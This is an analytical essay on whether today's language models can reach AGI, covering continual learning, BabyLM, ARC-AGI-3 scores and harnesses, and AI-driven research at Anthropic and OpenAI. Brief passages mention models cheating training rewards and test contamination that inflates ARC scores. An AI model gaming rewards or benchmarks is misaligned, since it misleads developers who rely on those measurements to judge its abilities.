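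After this exchange, Alex still found the idea plausible, though perhaps a little less so. Another participant, fairly convinced by Byrnes, doubted that a learner could fit the enormous number of sequential changes in a human brain into about ten steps of forming new concepts. But the participant also asked what would happen if a transformer's first layer could read the final layer's output for the previous token. The temporary activations could then carry complicated new ideas forward, while the fixed weights supplied only the rule for learning them. If this change were enough, chain of thought might be too, since it already sends information along the same path. The participant thought the difference between a full internal representation and a single token was too big for that to follow.

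Byrnes's argument seems to me stronger as a limit on depth than as a flat prohibition.

If a model had a hundred layers and needed five of them to reconstruct each new concept (both numbers are illustrative), it could handle twenty new concepts that build on one another. It would fail at a new branch of mathematics but might cope with the new ideas in a typical job. Retraining could then move those ideas into the weights and make room for more.

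Alex also replies, without addressing the question of depth, that models may not need much continual learning to automate AI research, because training has already taught them the concepts of statistics, deep learning, reinforcement learning and performance engineering. Alex thinks many easy improvements remain that need few new concepts. If so, a model that could not pass the linear-algebra test might still help build a system that could. Abram Demski makes a similar argument about the models' limitations in general.

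### What the argument leaves open

Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. He calls his point narrow. It does not cover how much of today's models' ability comes from imitation, or systems that keep training their own weights.

A commenter objected that Byrnes's argument was about imitation, while developers also train their models with reinforcement learning. Byrnes admitted that he had mixed up several beliefs, and listed them separately. One is that no training method, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, can teach a network with fixed weights to do large-scale continual learning. Another is that a closed system of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights.

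The belief about closed systems matters more for the choice between the two views. A pretrained model with added weight updates can still count as the current paradigm, so the sufficiency view doesn't depend on fixed weights. But it would be hard to defend if the updated models never learned anything conceptually new. Byrnes gives much less argument for this belief. When a commenter pointed to a new system that seemed to make mathematical progress the way humans do, he replied that it relied on the proof checker Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such tools existed. He then left the question to be settled later.

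### Notes, summaries and retraining

Developers already have several substitutes for learning on the job. *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* argues that the simplest of them may be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that it will always see and longer documentation that it can look up. The essay reports that this method already works reasonably well in its author's software projects. But models often save irrelevant notes or bring up a note where it doesn't belong, because it is hard for a model to judge what a fresh copy of itself will need to know.

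Notes can accumulate for a long time before they fill a model's context window. Suppose a model can read a million tokens at once and reserves half of them for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it saves only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts well over a year, and by then a better model could have taken over and condensed the notes.

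The essay also sketches how to train this skill. The model would finish a task and write notes, which fresh copies would then use on further tasks, most of them similar but about a tenth unrelated. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, minus a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes. The author has not tested the idea. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* thinks it would be difficult to use reinforcement learning this way because it is expensive and few open-ended training environments have rewards that a model cannot cheat.

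Summaries serve much the same purpose within a single long task. When the context window fills up, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from there. Another approach, recursive language models, keeps the text outside the window and lets the model search it with code and call copies of itself to read parts of it. According to a reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning*, this greatly improved results on long-text tasks, even when the text would have fitted in the window. With GPT-5, the median cost hardly changed, but the runs took several times as long.

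These results show that models can find and use more information, but not that they can learn concepts they lacked. The essay itself says that if models rely on notes alone, real gains in intelligence come only with the next generation of models. It argues that this is good enough because a new generation arrives every few months.

Retraining puts new material into the weights. One reader who publishes documentation on the open web notes that each new model knows more of it, with a delay of about a year. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a faster version, in which a company such as Anthropic collects successful coding sessions and trains a new model on them every month. The post calls this "only a bandaid" and expects it to produce very strong coding agents but not to fully automate jobs, because the model would gain general knowledge without keeping a continuous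 record of its own situation. Combining monthly retraining with good notes would meet part of this objection, though the post does not discuss doing so.

### Changing the weights directly

Updating a model's weights while it is in use runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the usual workaround, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The developer freezes the main network and trains a small set of additional weights, which take up about as much memory as a short phone video. This works for small changes but not for large new skills.

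Ordinary LoRA still needs a training run for each update. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana presented in February 2026, replaces that run with a second network trained to predict the additional weights that the run would have produced. The prediction is almost immediate, so the model can absorb new material without waiting for fine-tuning. A commenter called mishka cited this as evidence against the idea that language models are at an inherent disadvantage. Byrnes liked the work but did not count it as real continual learning. His distinction is fair, because getting a document into the weights quickly is different from building one new concept on another for years.

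Google's researchers have changed the architecture. In their Titans design, a small memory module updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a network some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. However, it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests did not measure whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, also doubted that it was enough. He later presented the "sleep" method in October 2026.

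Besides forgetting old material, networks that train on one thing after another can lose some of their ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, the problem appeared later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. Making models larger may therefore only delay the problem.

### The laboratories' predictions

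After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that would take more than a few years to solve, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that his company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, guessed that a solution was three to five big papers away.

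If Douglas meant a model that keeps learning by updating its weights during use, the prediction looks doubtful, because no leading laboratory appears to have released one by autumn 2026. Google's researchers were still presenting a prototype in October, and a rumour that summer of a breakthrough elsewhere remained unconfirmed.

The prediction does better if notes and long contexts count as learning. Amodei has suggested that longer contexts might be enough by themselves, and models with fixed weights now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2025. But on Byrnes's account, they could do so without learning anything new, so success on long tasks does not show that they are learning. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Asawa proposes measuring learning more directly by giving a system a series of related tasks and plotting its score against the number it has already done. If the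 system is learning the job, its scores should rise because of the earlier tasks, and it should keep what it has learned while correcting what turns out to be wrong.

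## What measurements of learning speed show

The complaint that language models learn slowly can mean that training them takes too much data, that reaching a given ability takes too much computing power, or that a finished model needs too much experience to master an unfamiliar task. A model could have one of these problems without the others. For example, it might need most of the internet for its training and then learn a new job within a week, and its employer would care only about how quickly it learned the job.

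AGI has to be able to learn new work, so its definition includes how much experience a finished model needs to do that. The definition doesn't include training data or compute, but needing huge amounts of data may be a sign that the training method lacks something the brain has, and the cost of compute affects how soon anyone can afford a better model.

### Words heard and words read

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that has run since 2023, tests how good a language model can get when trained on roughly as much language as a child hears. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that entrants train a model on fewer than 100 million words in one main track and fewer than 10 million in the other, while developers typically train current models on trillions. One to ten trillion words is 10,000 to 100,000 times the larger limit. A more generous guess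 is that a person takes in a billion tokens by adulthood and a large model trains on 50 trillion, which is 50,000 times as many.

The comparison is unfair because a child also sees and handles things, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. A language model also learns law, medicine and dozens of programming languages, and no person learns all of that. Nobody knows how much data it would take to train a model that knows only what one person knows.

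The BabyLM contest avoids some of this by holding the data fixed and giving every entry the same tests. Its organisers, Warstadt and colleagues (2023), reported that on these tests the first round's winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words. The tests concentrate on grammar and fairly simple language understanding, so the result doesn't mean that 100 million words are enough for a useful assistant. The training text was also richer than what a child hears. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of it was developmentally plausible, and the rest came from high-quality sources such as Wikipedia.

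In the second round, in 2024, entries that used more computing tended to score better, which suggests that developers can partly make up for scarce data with more computing. In a track that added images, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. That is a little evidence against the idea that children need so few words because they can also see, though captioned pictures capture only a small part of what a child experiences.

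The fourth and latest round, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps both word limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest that applies the idea to Chinese alone. These contests will show whether the successful tricks depend on English. They can't show whether the tricks would produce the general ability of a current chatbot from the number of words a child encounters, because no entrant has to attempt that.

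Critics such as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen take the size of the gap as a sign of missing algorithms. Defenders of the current paradigm mostly accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters as long as there is enough text to train on. Both sides therefore expected the gap to persist, so its persistence is hardly evidence for either. Benson-Tilsen predicted that nobody would build a model in the next few years that matched those of 2025 on a thousandth of the data. If someone did, the result would support the sufficiency view if the model learned by ordinary pretraining with better tricks, but it would be a success for a new paradigm if the model used a different central learning method.

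### Computing power for a given ability

Developers can measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing a new model needs to match an older model's score. One published estimate of the gain is about threefold a year, another is about sixfold, and the highest are 16- to 60-fold. The highest estimates are for catching up with existing models, which is easier than reaching the same level of ability first, because latecomers can copy known methods and train on the leading model's output.

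At a gain of r per year, a gap of size G takes log G / log r years to close. For a 10,000-fold gap this gives:

| Efficiency gain per year | Years to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 |

It is tempting to apply this to the gap in training data and conclude that language models will learn from as few words as people do by the mid-2030s at the latest. But the estimates are about computing, and a gain in computing need not be a gain in data. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

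C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the network uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. A design that uses only a tenth of its weights on any one token cuts C tenfold and leaves D as it was. Developers also make models cheaper by training a smaller network on more text, which lowers N and raises D. When a new model learns from text that an older one has written, its own training may look very economical, but only because someone else has already paid for the older model's data.

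More computing can also make up for less data. AlphaZero learned Go without any human games, but it had to play far more games against itself than a person could play in a lifetime. Similarly, training a language model on the same text many times reduces the amount of text needed but takes more computing. So even a method that learned from as few words as a child does might not bring AGI sooner, if it needed so much computing that training on more text would have worked just as well. For now, computing power and money seem more likely than text to limit language models.

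The sufficiency view depends on efficiency continuing to rise, especially if spending on computing slows towards 2030. But someone who holds the new-paradigm view has no reason to expect that rise to stop, so the estimates barely help to decide which view is right. If the sufficiency view is true, they matter much more for predicting when AGI will arrive, because it would take eight years with threefold gains and three with 16-fold gains.

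### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

ARC-AGI, a series of tests, is the best-known attempt to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle is different, so memorised answers don't help.

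*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes how long this version stayed hard for AI systems. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through small programs. Making language models bigger hardly helped, and even the base models of March 2026, which answer without reasoning first, do poorly. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts the network's weights during the test. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 then made rapid progress without changing their weights during the test.

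The second version, released in March 2025, takes people about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first. A team from NVIDIA won that year's contest with a score of 24%, using a fairly small model. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of them, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The test puzzles are then less unfamiliar to the model. There is some direct evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those match the colour code the ARC puzzles use, but the foundation had given the model only arrays of numbers and a prompt that mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The model had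 evidently seen a good deal of ARC material, though this doesn't show whether Google included it in the training data on purpose.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it presses one of at most five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. The player has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning by trying things, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts.

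The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. If a fairly strong human player finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system scores

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions, so the test measures how much experience a system needs and ignores how much computing it uses.

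The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of them finished, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that the average person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of those sessions that the average tester scored 48%. To get close to 100%, a system has to play like one of the better testers on every game.

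The best model in March scored 0.5%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra under different harness conditions. The harness is the program that presents the game to the model and controls what it can see of its earlier turns. ARC Prize keeps the "semi-private" games unpublished for testing commercial models.

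| 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | semi-private | standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | standard | 62.7% |
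| September | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | provider's | 99.9% |

Scores have risen further since then. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, but its GPT-6 score matches the result from the provider's harness, so these figures can't be safely compared with the 62.7%.

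The early scores were so low that they reflect a failure to learn the games more than slow learning. The foundation stops a run when a model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a finished level scores at least about (1/5)², or 4%. An overall score of 0.5% therefore means that even the best model failed to finish most levels.

With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of game levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that models would still need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly all-or-nothing, because a model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as a person.

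### Scaffolding

The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes in its replies. OpenAI found that it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn, and that it dropped the oldest moves once the record got long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The provider's harness, which ARC Prize used for Astra's 99.9% score, also keeps the reasoning and summarises old material.

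These features greatly affect scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores 96.7% in the provider's harness with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. TNW also corrects its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% as if the conditions were the same.

But the harness can't account for the whole rise, because the model itself also improved a great deal. Under the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. When the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material, the score rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, even though the earlier score came from the public games, which are easier.

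Which harness is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize defended its choice to The Decoder, saying that a standard setup without provider-specific settings allows fair comparisons between companies. It still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The provider's harness seems more relevant to a forecast about AGI, because it contains no advice about the games, customers can use the same features, and a person would probably play badly too if, after each move, they forgot every thought they hadn't written down.

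Scaffolding that does contain advice can raise scores sharply on some games. In one test by the foundation, a harness that researchers had built around three of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of a game outside those three. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.4 on the public games by using manuals written by an agent running on GPT-5.6. Agno makes software for AI agents, so it has an interest in the result. If the report is right, a fairly cheap model can play very well once another agent has done the learning, so its score doesn't measure how fast it learns.

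Strands Agents, another maker of agent software, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with a general-purpose harness. If that result holds for games the model had never seen, Opus 5 must already have had most of the necessary ability when ARC Prize scored it at 30.2%, and part of the rise between July and September came from making better use of that ability.

Some of the early failures may also have come from trouble perceiving the games. A person sees a picture, but a model working from text gets 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on the test depend on perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees that perception is the limit, because the models could play some games through the same interface once they had the right strategy. This shows that they could read those games, but not necessarily well enough to discover the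 strategy themselves.

### Preparation or faster learning

The foundation tried to limit how much companies could prepare their models for the test. It published 25 games and kept 110 private, and it made the private ones harder and deliberately different. Its official scores are also meant to exclude systems built for the test. However, it can't inspect what a company trained its model on. A company could generate thousands of games in the same format and reward a model for working out their rules. The private games would then be new to the model only in their details.

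If companies had done this, one would expect scores to rise quickly, and three companies did go from below 1% to above 97% within eight months of the launch. But one would expect the same if their models had improved in general. A weaker model, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the old puzzles doesn't automatically carry over to the games. Either the leading models have a more general ability that Inkling lacks, or their developers have worked on this kind of game and Thinking Machines hasn't.

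Astra's notes are better evidence that it learns while it plays. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. A model that had memorised the games wouldn't need such notes. A model that had practised on many similar games might well write them, but it would then have learned how to learn such games, which is part of what the critics said was missing. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra was a step change "in how efficiently it learns".

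The clean way to separate preparation from general ability is to test models on a format released after their training. ARC-AGI-3 did this at its launch, and models that reasoned well on the earlier puzzles scored below 1%. That result now looks like weaker evidence against the models than it did in March, because the standard harness caused some of the low scores. But it is still a reason to expect scores to drop again on the next new format, at least at first.

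Astra also used a lot of computing to keep its number of actions low. Its best run on the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while the foundation paid its human testers around $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Using more computing to save actions is worthwhile where experience is hard to get, as in a laboratory or a hospital, but not where anyone can easily try things.

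This measurement favours the sufficiency view more than any other so far. Critics had pointed to weak performance on novel tasks and low sample efficiency as signs of a missing ingredient, and anyone who believed them should have been surprised when language models reached human efficiency on unfamiliar games within half a year. The strength of the evidence depends on how much preparation went into the result and how novel the games are. The games all use a few basic ideas, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and pursuit, and have fixed rules and a definite goal. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's records to heavy optimisation, not general intelligence, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

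The game results do little to weaken Steven Byrnes's argument about fixed weights. Most of the games take a person a few minutes, and the foundation aims for no more than about 20. Even if a model can build only a limited number of new ideas on top of one another before its weights have to change, that may be enough for a game this short.

### Learning over weeks and months

Longer games already test whether a model can keep going. In 2025, a Claude model's slow progress through a Pokémon game was used as an argument against language models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has now finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. But people have written about that game for twenty years, so finishing it shows persistence more than learning. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test of learning because it came out after the model's training data ended, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge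 in it. However, the first *Slay the Spire* is well known, and much of what a player knows about it should carry over to the sequel.

OpenAI's comparison of the two harnesses can serve as a small experiment on learning from experience, because the model and the games were the same and only the amount of past reasoning the model could use changed. The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% suggests that the model benefits a lot from its own experience even when its weights are fixed. But some of the gain probably came from remembering an unfinished plan, which isn't learning.

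Other researchers are trying to improve what a model keeps. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes an agent that reviews its memory at regular intervals and whenever it loses a game or completes a level. Each entry has a confidence rating, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for something the agent has confirmed repeatedly. This addresses a known weakness of notes, that a mistaken early guess can mislead every later attempt. Karten compares this agent with another on the 25 public games. Both use the same underlying model, so any difference in score comes from how they manage their memory and other tools.

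An agent's work can also get worse with experience. *SlopCodeBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues listed in the writer Gwern Branwen's *'continual learning' directory*, measures how the work of coding agents degrades over long tasks in which they build on what they did before. This decline is a problem for anyone who wants an AI employee. It doesn't prove that the agent has failed to learn, because an agent that keeps extending its own code has to deal with its earlier mistakes, as human programmers do.

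None of these tests lasts the six months a new employee takes to become valuable. A six-month test could extend Asawa's proposal by giving several copies of a model the same long series of tasks in an unfamiliar organisation. One copy would start each task fresh, one would keep notes, and one would keep notes and also train its weights on its own work. Human newcomers would do the same tasks for comparison. If the sufficiency view is right, the copy with notes, or at least the one with changing weights, should keep improving for about as long as the people do. Byrnes expects the copy with notes to level off once the work requires new concepts that build on other new concepts, and he doubts that training the weights on the model's own output would help much. If both of these learning copies levelled off after a few weeks while the people kept improving, that would be much stronger evidence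 for a missing ingredient than any gap in training data.

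## What the automation of AI research shows

AI companies already use their models as something like employees, and much of the work they give the models is AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. It explains that AI companies can automate this work sooner than others can automate theirs because their staff know which tasks suit their models, and build and test new models with their own tasks in mind. One participant had used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself.

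### What each view predicts

AI research consists roughly of engineering and judgement. Engineering includes writing code, running experiments and fixing bugs. Judgement includes forming hypotheses, deciding which experiments deserve computing power, and interpreting odd results. On the sufficiency view, language models take over the engineering and then the judgement, and progress speeds up as they do more of the work. On the new-paradigm view, engineering gets much faster while new ideas stay about as scarce.

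For the first few years these predictions look much the same, because the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a project takes ten weeks, eight of them for engineering, and AI makes engineering ten times faster, the engineering takes 0.8 weeks. Everything else still takes two weeks, so the project takes 2.8 weeks and runs about 3.6 times faster. The part that AI can't speed up grows from a fifth of the project's time to about 70%. Even if engineering took no time, the project would still take two weeks, so it could never run more than five times faster.

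A speed-up of two or three times is therefore consistent with both views. People who hold the sufficiency view expect it to keep growing as models acquire judgement, while those who hold the new-paradigm view expect it to level off. A tenfold speed-up would count against the claim that language models can't do a fifth of the work, though someone who had made that claim could still say that a twentieth is out of reach.

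The calculation assumes that researchers will keep doing the same mix of work, but they may not. A team that can test a hundred ideas a month can choose them less carefully than a team that can test three. But every test uses computing power, which OpenAI expects may become a more important limit as others ease.

### Language models that find their own replacement

Even if language models fall short of AGI, they could help people find the paradigm that reaches it. Abram Demski's timeline relies partly on a similar idea, since he expects models that are good at AI research to help overcome their own remaining limitations.

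One objection is that inventing a paradigm may take the ability that language models lack. Steven Byrnes describes a possible chicken-and-egg problem, in which AI may be less useful the more ingenuity a task needs, and automating ingenuity may itself take a lot of ingenuity. Daniel Kokotajlo rejects both assumptions. He doubts that building AI that can think of new paradigms requires a new paradigm, and he expects fast, skilled coding to help people come up with paradigms too.

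Byrnes's example is belief propagation, an algorithm Judea Pearl came up with in 1982 for reasoning about many connected probabilities. It needs so little computing that it would have run on a 1960s mainframe. Byrnes therefore doubts that powerful computers and automated engineers would have produced it earlier.

Robert Gallager had already published the method in 1962 as a way to correct errors in transmitted messages. Radford Neal, who recognised in 1996 that Gallager's method and Pearl's were the same, replied to Byrnes that AI might speed up research just by linking known ideas. Another reader imagined someone in the 1960s with a probability problem and an AI system that could read every paper and report which ones might help, which would have led them to Gallager's. But the same reader pointed out that the real breakthrough was the generalisation that covered both methods, since Gallager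 hadn't noticed how widely his applied and Pearl had at first restricted his to problems where it gave exact answers.

The history supports Demski on finding the pieces, since language models have read far more than any researcher and should be good at noticing when one field has already solved another's problem. It doesn't show whether a model could see the general method behind two special cases. One commenter thought this kind of step is ordinary engineering. The methods DeepMind combined in its Go program AlphaGo had all appeared in earlier game-playing programs, and the combination looked like a breakthrough only after it worked.

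Byrnes's other beliefs give reasons both to expect AI agents to find the next paradigm and to doubt that they will. If it is already an obscure proposal that needs very little computing, agents could try every neglected proposal at fairly low cost. But if it will look useless until it is almost finished, an agent that judged proposals by their early results would reject it along with the hopeless ones.

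AI help could raise the Lindy estimate of a 36% chance of AGI from a new paradigm within ten years, which allows five years for development. If AI halves the development time without speeding up the search for the advance, the chance rises to 45%. If AI instead doubles the speed of the search and leaves the development time unchanged, the chance rises to 53%, the same as if development took no time at all. Doing both raises it to about 62%. These figures have all the weaknesses of the Lindy rule, but they show why someone who expects a new paradigm should care more about AI's help with ideas than its help with code.

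### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

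To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate instances of Claude assigned the automation levels.

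The ratings are not independent, because the model was rating its own maker's use of it. Even if they are fair, the jump from 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. Well over half of the work is now at AL3, just below the threshold, so a modest improvement across many similar tasks can push a large share over it within months. The total also doesn't show whether Claude leads a quarter of every kind of research work or most of the routine engineering and none of the judgement, which is the point on which the two views disagree.

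Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) works out what this implies for a researcher's total output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Every economic model he uses implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled that output. He labels this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. In one simple model, output is proportional to code raised to the power a, times other work raised to the power 1 − a. If the amount of other work is unchanged, eight times the code gives twice the output when a is one third, and 2.8 times when a is one half.

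The assumption about quality is the weak point. When writing code takes almost no effort, people produce code they wouldn't have bothered with before, and somebody still has to check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Employees give much larger estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That is double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same size as the company's. A person who becomes 12 times as fast at half of a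 job does the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that research. Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

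The two statements are compatible because they compare different things. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the growth of capabilities in October 2026 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts the new rate at plausibly 1.3 to 3 times the old one and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to 1.8 times what it was, which is less than double.

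By the bottleneck formula, AI could nearly double the pace of research by making half of the work ten times faster and doing nothing for the rest, so a speedup of that size doesn't require AI to have any research ideas. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists with the research and that its fully autonomous contributions play a small part so far, though METR saw signs that this part would soon grow. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with much of the report. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that on METR's account AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

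METR says its estimate may be too high because the capability index covers tasks that are easy to verify and because progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. The estimate rose over the autumn. Zvi lists figures of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 in METR's analysis of the index. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from adding unreleased models, so it doesn't mean that research sped up in the weeks between those two estimates.

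Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks, which makes the two views harder to weigh because they differ on whether research is approaching one.

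### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Attendance had fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team had stopped holding them.

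The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A single short hint counts as an intervention, so this doesn't mean people did half the work. But if the task would have failed without the hint, AI hasn't automated it. A program judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes, so the remaining tasks were probably tidier than research usually is.

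OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every category between January and August, especially in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. That small share is weak evidence for the new-paradigm view because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision to abandon a line of research can take one sentence, while carrying out a decision can take thousands of lines of code, so planning would be a small fraction even if agents did all of it.

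OpenAI gives a more informative description of how it works, in which people still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. A company might leave these decisions to people because its models would choose badly, but it might also do so for safety or because nobody wants to let a model make a billion-dollar choice.

Kirgis and colleagues tested research judgement more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both of the resulting studies. Repeating one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. The work covered only two papers, and developers have since released stronger models.

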